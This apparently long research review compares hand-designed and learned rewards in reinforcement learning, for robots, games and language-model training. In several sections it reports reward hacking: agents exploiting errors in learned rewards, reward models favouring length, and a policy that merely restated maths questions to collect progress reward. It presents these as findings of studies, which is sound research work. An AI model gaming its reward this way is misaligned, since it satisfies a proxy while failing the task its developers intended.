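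An experiment could separate most of these explanations. The researchers could show random pairs twice to the same person, and also to several independent people, from more than one angle. How often people agreed with themselves and each other would give a realistic ceiling for any formula's agreement with them. They could then refit the weights of the formula's three parts to half of the labels and test them on the other half. If agreement rose to the ceiling, the cause was weighting, but if it rose only after they added new measurements, such as roundness, the cause was coverage. Showing complete loops instead of short clips would reduce the role of foresight, because a drone that completes a loop ends up roughly where it started.

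### How people design rewards by hand

Published rewards can contain much larger errors than a neglected aspect of style. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews rewards from 19 publications, 13 of which clearly included shaping terms. These terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, for example, or penalised them for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The review looked closely at eight of the 13 publications, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether they left the best policy unchanged. Such terms can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning.

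The review also tested nine rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half of its journey and then crashes. Seven gave the car that crashed a higher total. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. With 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 5 points for a crash, a car that crashes after 10 kilometres gets 5 points and a parked car gets none. This reward already has a term for crashes, so the error is in the weighting, and a larger penalty would correct it.

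A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still tolerate too many crashes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a reward that totals 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours it over a parked car. The two driving rewards that passed the first test also accept far too much risk. The more cautious of them would favour driving over staying parked even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the review's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

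In the grid world with food and water, Booth and colleagues studied how such errors arise. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of their experts added shaping. Most (83%) reasoned about how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 at every step adds up to more than the reward from an occasional meal.

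Booth and colleagues also measured how much a reward's usefulness depends on the learner. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and for each discount factor ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. In a smaller experiment with 107 rewards the experts had written, correlations between different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one of these rewards, DDQN accumulated 232,055 steps without hunger during training, and A2C accumulated 107.

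A learned reward can beat a hand-designed one simply because someone tuned the hand-designed reward for a different algorithm. For two of the four algorithms, the sparse reward was the best of the 107, so dense hand-designed rewards do not always speed up learning.

People find it hard to choose reward weights even when someone else has chosen the features. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) gave people sliders for the weights and showed them the behaviour the reward should produce. People either looked for a single set of weights that worked in every training environment or tuned the weights separately for each environment, after which a statistical method inferred a common reward. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, separate tuning took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of a learned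 reward's advantage could come from dividing a hard design problem into many easy judgements.

### Measuring agreement between a reward and a person

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turns the kind of comparison made in the drone study into a score from −1 to 1:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that are ties only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that are ties only for the person. The drone labels give P = 561, Q = 363, X = 0 and Y = 76, so the coefficient is 198 / √(924 × 1,000), or about 0.21.

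Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the compared runs have the same distribution of starting states. The drone clips began at different points in the flight, so a better-shaped version of the same reward might not have scored 0.21. To detect missing features without being misled by shaping, researchers should compare complete runs from a common start.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose rewards that trained good agents 41% more often with access to the coefficient, but they only had to pick between two finished rewards for the food-and-water task. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had compared 148 pairs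 of landings, and the participants saw 15 of these judgements. All participants could check which landing in each pair earned more under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Both groups worked with the same eight features, so coverage can't explain the gain. Muslimani and colleagues measured landings near the end of training, so the benefit was in final performance rather than learning speed. Both groups also had most of the same information, and apparently a single number showing whether a change of weights was an improvement made the difference.

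A language model can choose the features while preferences determine their weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tried this on simulated pandemic, diabetes and traffic problems. Language models first proposed measurable features, such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of a lockdown. The system then made up feature totals for imaginary runs, and a labeller judged which run was better. Because the system drew each total independently, the comparisons had variation that real runs often lack.

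The resulting rewards agreed with the true reward much better than rewards that a language model wrote directly, even when the model's instructions described the true reward in great detail. A program or a language model provided the labels, and the study measured agreement using the alignment coefficient on 500 real runs. It therefore tests whether comparisons can recover suitable weights, rather than whether people like the resulting behaviour.

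### Racing against an expert's reward

The agent GT Sophy has beaten top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over a long time, which makes it an unusually strong hand-designed baseline. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match that baseline in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, starting from a one-sentence instruction to win races, obey the rules and be a good sport.

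In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards as weighted sums, and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. The language model used these comments in the next round. The system used preferences to help choose among the written formulas, not to train a reward network.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times and raced each final agent from last place against 19 cars. They disqualified agents that spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten agents met this standard, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. Without human comments, only three of ten met the standard and one beat GT Sophy. The comments therefore seem to have helped agents most in staying within these limits. The agents that beat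 GT Sophy also show that a reward refined by experts can leave room for better final performance, although picking the best of ten attempts exaggerates how reliably this method achieves it.

To test whether the rewards differed in their components or only in their weights, Ma and colleagues then retuned the weights of each generated reward to match a reference reward as closely as possible. When the reference was the best generated reward, the correlation rose to nearly 1, so the generated rewards contained much the same components and differed mainly in their weights. Retuning also raised the correlation with GT Sophy's reward, but a clear difference remained. Some of that difference could come from shaping, which affects raw correlations.

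In the study, ten people familiar with the game judged pairs of agents and agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. The vision-language model agreed with them 74.1% of the time. If drone flights are about as hard to judge, even an excellent formula might match a labeller on only about 80% of pairs. The 60.7% would still be low, but less of its gap from perfect agreement would need explaining.

Agreement on a few pairs is a poor guide to training results. It took about 100 comparisons for the alignment coefficient to predict comfortably better than chance which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. The system collected ten comparisons per round, so Ma and colleagues doubt that filtering rewards by the coefficient helped much.

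### Keeping the formula and adding a learned term

When a learned reward replaces a hand-designed one, the agent may gain information the formula lacked but lose information the labels failed to convey, and the final score shows only the net effect. An experimenter can isolate the gain by keeping the hand-designed reward r and adding a learned term g. One agent trains on r and another on r + g, with the same algorithm and settings, so g is the only difference between them.

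The extra term could still help for reasons unrelated to the human judgements, such as by changing the scale of the reward. A good control would be a second learned term, fitted to the same clips but with labels computed from r. If the term fitted to human labels works better, the human judgements must have contributed something. The experimenter can also test for pure shaping by gradually removing g once the agent has learned the task and checking whether the good behaviour lasts.

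### Repairing flawed rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used a learned term to correct rewards that were known to be wrong. Two of these came from Pan and colleagues. Their traffic reward led cars to block a slip road, and their pandemic reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules in place when few people were infected. A diabetes reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, tomatoes appeared watered whenever the agent stood at a sprinkler.

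Preference-Based Reward Repair alternates between training a policy and correcting the reward. In each round, a labeller compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, which need not be good. Without the reference policy, the labeller might never see a car merge properly.

The method also limits where the correction may change the reward. Suppose the flawed formula gives 10 to a run that blocks the slip road and 8 to one that merges, and the labeller prefers the second. The correction could match this preference by raising the 8 or lowering the 10. One penalty makes it more likely to lower the 10, because the method assumes that flawed rewards usually score bad behaviour too highly. A second penalty keeps the correction close to zero where the formula and the labeller agree. Both penalties weaken over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

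Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared repairing a hand-designed reward with learning one from scratch, using three runs per method and scoring every policy on the true reward. After two rounds of correction, the repaired rewards led to much better policies in three of the four environments and equally good ones in traffic. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative in all four. Repair was faster in that it needed fewer comparisons, because the labels only had to correct the formula instead of conveying the whole task.

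A rival method also added a learned correction to the formula, but it used the standard loss and did not compare the agent with a reference policy. It learned less efficiently, so the choice of comparisons mattered as well as the decision to keep the formula.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the finished rewards, and these worked reliably with different random seeds. McKinney and colleagues had found that rewards learned from scratch often fail this test. Longer training did not hurt results in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually worsened them in the diabetes task, so some exploitable errors probably remained.

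All the labels came from a program that used the true reward. The researchers left features out of the original rewards or gave them faulty weights, and the experiments show that comparisons can correct both faults. The experiments can't show how often real designers make such mistakes, or whether people's labels would correct them as well as the program's did.

### A human term for a navigating robot

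*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trains a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a hand-designed task reward plus a term learned from people. The task reward already covers progress, collisions, closeness to obstacles and smooth control. The researchers collected 350 human comparisons, together with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and fitted a small network to them. They added the network's output to the task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

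With the added term, the robot reached its goal in 77.5% of attempts, up from 67.5%, and its path was about as long as before. The task reward already included the qualities that people gave as reasons for their judgements, although the researchers say it does not explicitly encode human preferences. Better weighting or easier learning is therefore at least as likely as feature coverage to explain the improvement.

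The researchers also trained some versions of the network to predict people's reasons as well as their choices, and penalized some versions for rewards that were large or changed quickly from step to step. Three people then compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Training of the human term | Success at weight 0.1 | Approval at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 | Approval at weight 0.2 |
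|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

With comparisons alone, the robot succeeded about as often as with the task reward alone, and the judges usually preferred the other path in each pair. The penalty, which contains no information about what people want, improved approval at least as much as the reasons did, so extra human information about features was not the main cause of the higher approval. A smoother learned reward may be easier to learn from, or less likely to contain errors that the agent can exploit.

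The standard deviations were mostly between 2 and 8 percentage points, so the large jumps in approval are probably real, but the ranking of the last three versions is uncertain. The study also had only three judges. Still, it is the only one of these studies in which people judged finished behaviour blind.

### Speed, score or approval

These studies contain little evidence that human judgements help an agent learn in fewer steps than a good hand-designed reward. The drone trained more successfully on its designer's formula than on a standard reward learned from synthetic labels, and there is no comparable score for human labels. In the repair experiments, the learner needed fewer comparisons but not less practice.

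Lunar Lander, Gran Turismo, the repaired simulations and the navigating robot all showed gains, mostly in final task performance. In Lunar Lander the features were fixed, so the improvement came from better weights. Better weights also seem to explain much of both the upright rule's benefit for Ant and MAPL's improvement in speed tracking. Coverage is clearly responsible for some of the improvement only in the repair experiments, because the researchers had deliberately removed a feature.

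Human approval rose in the navigation study mainly when the researchers changed how they fitted the reward. People have not yet judged the result of the drone study. Independent viewers could watch real flights by the drone trained on the formula and the one trained on its designer's labels, without knowing which was which. If they consistently preferred the second drone, the designer had taught it something that the formula left out or weighted badly.

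## Evidence from language-model training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy. Developers usually start with a model trained to imitate good examples, then train it on a learned reward and penalise it for departing too far from the original model. Labellers compare whole responses to the same prompt, so the reward model scores whole responses, and the policy receives this reward only after it has written its last token.

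A learned reward of this kind is as sparse as a success signal, so it can't speed up learning by arriving early, as a robot's learned reward can. Hand-designed rewards also arrive only once. They include formulas that count the words shared with a reference text, programs that check the final answer to a maths problem, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another language model uses to grade the response. Comparing a learned reward with one of these mainly tests features and weights. To study shaping, researchers have to change the spacing between a reward's scores or the point at which it gives them.

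### Learned rewards and word overlap

ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. Programs trained on a reward learned from human ratings wrote summaries that people rated significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

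Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with rewards learned from human preferences. They fitted reward models to 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A language model then wrote N summaries of each post, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest learned reward. As N grew, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by learned reward.

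Shaping can't explain this difference, because the procedure only picks among finished summaries and no policy learns from the reward. The learned reward must have covered features that ROUGE omits or weighted features better. Further tests suggest what some of these features were. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Reversing roles leaves most of the words unchanged, so a count of shared words would barely change.

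ROUGE also became less useful as summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate, but on about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

The learned reward had faults too. It was biased towards longer summaries, scoring a shortened edit above the original only 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred the shortened edit 76.4% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap in human preference between the largest model trained on feedback and the same-sized model trained to imitate. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised an earlier reward model too strongly, labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

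### How much of the gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how well a hand-designed reward would do if it considered nothing except length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks: answering general questions, answering technical questions and holding conversations. The length reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target that the researchers chose for each task. For general questions L was 156 tokens, so a response of 156 tokens earned 1 and a response of 100 tokens earned 0.64.

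The table shows how often a panel of simulated judges preferred each method's responses to those of the original model. In the third method, the original model wrote eight responses and the researchers kept the longest.

| Task | Learned reward | Length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% | 52% |

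The length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three tasks. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training on the learned reward, only 2% of the increase in that reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions. The reward models had access to the whole text but relied heavily on length, a correlated feature, much as the robot arm's reward model relied on joint speed.

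The simulated judges may favour long responses, but training for length must also have improved something other than length. For general questions, the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens, against 230 for the model trained on the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight responses gave an average of 141 tokens but did worse than both. The researchers suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model kept the length-trained model from padding its responses with repetition, so it added detail instead. Without the penalty, the length reward's results fell to 53% for general questions and 51% for conversation.

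One reason for the reward models' narrowness is their training data. After the researchers balanced the comparisons of general answers so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. It had apparently learned little besides length that predicted people's choices. Stiennon and colleagues had used only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and they trained their labellers closely, so their comparisons probably contained more information about features other than length.

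### Features that people reward without naming them

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that, of the text features it measured, length had the strongest association with people's ratings of responses, although its survey of people's priorities had not asked about length. The model that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven text measures raised this to 22.6%, adding features outside the survey raised it to 23.1%, and adding both raised it to 25.6%. A rubric based only on what people say they want could therefore omit about half of what these features explain. A learned reward can pick up the omitted half, which people might not endorse on reflection.

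Researchers can also look for features inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found features whose activity rose with human preference, including one for structured calculation or programming and one for ethical considerations such as privacy. Reward models therefore represent more than length, but we can't tell from a feature's presence how much a policy gains by exploiting it.

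People also differ in what they like. If half prefer cautious responses and half prefer bold ones, a single reward fitted to everyone's choices may give caution a weight near zero even though everyone cares about it. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, address this by splitting the reward into a part shared by the population and a part for each person. In a test with artificial data, the method recovered the individual preferences the researchers had built into the data.

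### Rubrics as hand-designed rewards

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) formulates a rubric reward as a weighted sum of features, with the criteria as the features. A criterion can now be a sentence such as "does not overstate certainty", which a language model can mark but which would be hard to write as code.

The case for rubrics is that they let people see what is being rewarded. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that an opaque network fitted to comparisons is prone to exploitation, but acknowledges that automatically written rubrics are often coarse and repetitive. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues built an unusually broad rubric. They derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and used 89 in their experiments. Three open language models scored candidate responses on these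 criteria and also ranked the responses. The researchers then fitted weights to predict the rankings from the scores.

For two of the three language models, the rubric agreed with established neural reward models about as often as the reward models agreed with one another on prompts that test helpfulness and harmfulness. Agreement was lower for the third language model and on other kinds of prompt. A long list of named criteria can therefore reproduce much of what a learned reward responds to, at least in some areas.

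Gaebler and colleagues trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate response to each prompt. They then changed a few scoring weights while keeping the prompts, candidates and training method the same. Raising the weight for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones made responses more conservative, even on topics left out of training. Raising the weight for fulfilling requests made responses both more helpful and more harmful. Changing the weights alone can produce large changes in final behaviour, in some cases as large as the differences among existing models.

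The same study shows that narrower coverage can be an advantage. When the training labels had a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced it, but rubric rewards passed on much less of it. A network that takes the whole text as input can learn any feature that predicts the labels, including features the developer would never have put in a reward.

Training with rubrics can also make responses shorter rather than longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Its responses shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the number of test responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. With so few test prompts, the improvement could be partly luck. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. This suggests that training was unstable, not that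 the model was exploiting the rubric, because exploitation would have kept raising the score.

The way a rubric's marks are combined also matters. A criterion that all of the policy's current responses meet can't show which response is better, however important it is. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a method from exam scoring to give more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the current responses. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the method scored 1.7 points higher than the standard training method. This reweighting is also a form of guidance, because its purpose is to help the learner at its current stage.

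### Foresight in a single response

A labeller's foresight may be one source of shaping in robot tasks and games. Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to conversation, where each response is an action and the user's reply leads to the next state. Developers train models such as ChatGPT to maximise the learned score of the current response and ignore all later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Ignoring later turns makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage, which already accounts for later consequences, but is odd if the score is a reward, because rewards are meant to be summed over a task.

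This reading explains why an apparently short-sighted method can work in conversation, but it doesn't predict faster learning. The code is the same under both readings, which differ only in what the score means.

Modelling preferences by regret instead of return also makes little difference for tasks that end after one response, such as summarising a post. Both responses start from the same prompt and finish the task, with no chance events in between. Suppose the best possible response is worth 10 and the two being compared are worth 7 and 4. Their regrets are 3 and 6, so the responses differ by 3 whether the labeller judges by regret or return, and the predicted choice is the same. Knox and colleagues note this equivalence themselves.

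Labellers can use more foresight when judging a conversation. They might prefer a tutor's guiding question to a complete answer because of what the student will learn later. But the evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task of driving a van around a grid, and people may find it much harder to anticipate how a conversation will go. Even if they can, the reward still arrives after the last token, so it doesn't identify which words made the response good.

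### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

How easily a policy learns from a reward can still depend on how far apart the reward scores different responses. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank A first, but the gap between the scores, which drives learning, is 40 times larger under the first model.

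Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the rewards over the responses that the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance measured at the start of training and averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one, and it doesn't depend on how accurately the reward model ranks responses. The proof assumes that the learner takes very small steps and knows the exact direction of improvement.

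Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 40 would remove the problem in the example, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale in their experiments. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if most of its range separates responses that the policy rarely generates.

The experiments treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label comparisons. They included five new reward models, fitted with varying shares of comparisons that involved the policy's own responses, and a compressed version of the true reward, which kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table covers four of these seven rewards.

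| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from other responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model three times on each reward. The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner, and some got worse as they exploited errors in those rewards.

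As in the 2017 robot experiments, the labels came from the true reward, so feature coverage can't explain the gain. The evidence that the gain came from easier learning is stronger here, because the researchers had equalised the scale of the rewards and the advantage faded with training. Potential-based shaping isn't the cause, because it would leave the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt unchanged. Where training also penalises departures from the original model, changing these differences can change the final policy as well as the speed of learning.

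Accuracy still matters. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a measure combining the two. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them built to be accurate and slow. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policies. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, just as the usefulness of the grid-world rewards depended on the learning algorithm.

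### Spreading the reward over tokens

Another way to help the learner is to give it the same total reward in parts as it writes the response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward among the response's tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which the model already computes and which indicate roughly how much each token contributed to the score. If a response scores 8 and a token has a quarter of the attention, the policy receives 2 when it writes that token.

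Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping. The usual guarantee requires the potential to return to 0 at the end of a response, and theirs doesn't. The best policies still stay the same, because the partial rewards add up to the original reward for every complete response. The features and weights are therefore unchanged too, so the comparison tests only the effect of timing.

The table compares this method with giving the whole reward at the end and with spreading it evenly over all tokens. It shows the average learned reward during training, which reflects both how quickly the reward rose and its final level.

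| Task | Paid at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarising posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answering requests | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, spreading the reward by attention matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps and then surpassed it. Spreading the reward evenly made the average worse on this task, so the placement of the reward mattered. On answering requests, spreading it evenly produced most of the gain, so giving the reward earlier probably helped. The gain on summaries was small enough to be due to chance.

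The timing of the reward also mattered more for longer responses. When the researchers required reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, training with the reward at the end often collapsed, while all the methods that spread the reward across the response remained stable. The researchers had not tuned each method extensively, so better settings might have prevented the collapses.

An automatic judge preferred the responses of the model trained with attention-based rewards to those of the ordinary model 69.3% of the time, although in theory the finished policies should have been equally good. The reward model contained the same information in both cases, so easier learning alone can produce a large difference in apparent quality if training stops or gets stuck before reaching the best policy.

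Attention weights are a crude way to assign credit because they are all positive, so a bad sentence in a good response still receives a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that rewards each stretch of text according to how much it adds to the score when combined with other parts of the response.

### Rewarding progress in mathematical reasoning

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but a correct answer doesn't show which steps led to it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward each step for how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance before and after the step by having another policy, the prover, complete the solution many times from each point. They then train a network to predict the change.

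Rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of success is different from rewarding the chance itself. One step might lower the chance by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A reward for the chance alone could favour the first step because it started from a better position. When the researchers used such a reward with a strong prover, the policy learned only to restate the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

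The prover must also suit the policy. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 20% to 40%. A prover that gets four attempts, and succeeds if any of them is right, improves from 59% to 87%, so the reward for the step is 0.28. With 32 attempts, the prover would succeed more than 99.9% of the time with or without the step, so the reward would be almost zero. A very weak prover is also uninformative because it nearly always fails. This is the same problem as low reward variance, but at the level of single steps.

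Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the final-answer reward, with and without the progress reward. Adding the progress reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, whereas earlier automatic step rewards had raised it by only 1 or 2. Models trained with the progress reward also matched the accuracy of those trained without it in about one-sixth as many training iterations. This comparison excludes the many partial solutions needed to train the progress reward itself.

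The progress reward depends only on whether answers are correct, not on human preferences, so the gain comes from guidance rather than coverage. The reward also affected exploration by giving the policy credit for useful steps in failed attempts. With a search added, the policy solved problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't quite apply, because the method credits a step with its own progress but not with the progress that later steps gain or lose. It could therefore favour steps that suit the prover better than they suit the policy.

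### Combining learned rewards with answer checks

Checking programs often reject right answers in an unexpected format, and they give every wrong answer the same reward. A learned reward might correct both weaknesses. The second can stop learning altogether, because a widely used algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and learns nothing if they all receive the same reward.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three checking programs and a learned reward on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The programs recognised 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct answers. The learned reward, with a low passing mark, recognised 92% but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

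The combined reward, HERO, uses the check to sort answers into two groups and the learned reward to rank them within each group. With a range of 0.1, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. A persuasive wrong answer that fails the check therefore can't receive a higher reward than an answer that passes. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the learned scores vary widely.

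The table shows the average percentage of problems solved by a 4-billion-parameter model. Before this training, the model solved 48.2% of the easily checked test problems and 47.1% of the others.

| Training problems | Test problems | Learned reward | Answer check | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
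| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

When the training problems were easy to check, the program made few mistakes, so the learned reward had little to correct. The gain there probably came mostly from guidance, because the learned reward distinguished among answers that the program had marked the same. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones, which is what one would expect if the main benefit was a signal from failed attempts. Part of the gain came from giving certain problems extra influence. Without this, HERO solved 60.8% of the easily checked test problems instead of 62.0%.

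When the training problems were hard to check, the learned reward also supplied information that the program lacked. Training with the program alone made the model slightly worse on easily checked tests, while training with the learned reward alone worked nearly as well as HERO. But the missing information was mostly about correctness, which the program was already meant to measure, so the learned reward mostly improved the measurement of an existing feature rather than covering a new one. The tests counted only correct answers, so they couldn't have detected a gain in clarity or style.

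An experimenter could separate guidance from better measurement by first correcting the program's marks by hand and then adding the learned reward. Any remaining gain would have to come from guidance or from a change in how much influence each problem has.

Tao and colleagues also found that HERO improved a weaker model, though on one set of hard-to-check problems that model did worse with HERO than with either reward alone. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference to the main results. The score rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on easily checked problems and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on one hard-to-check set.
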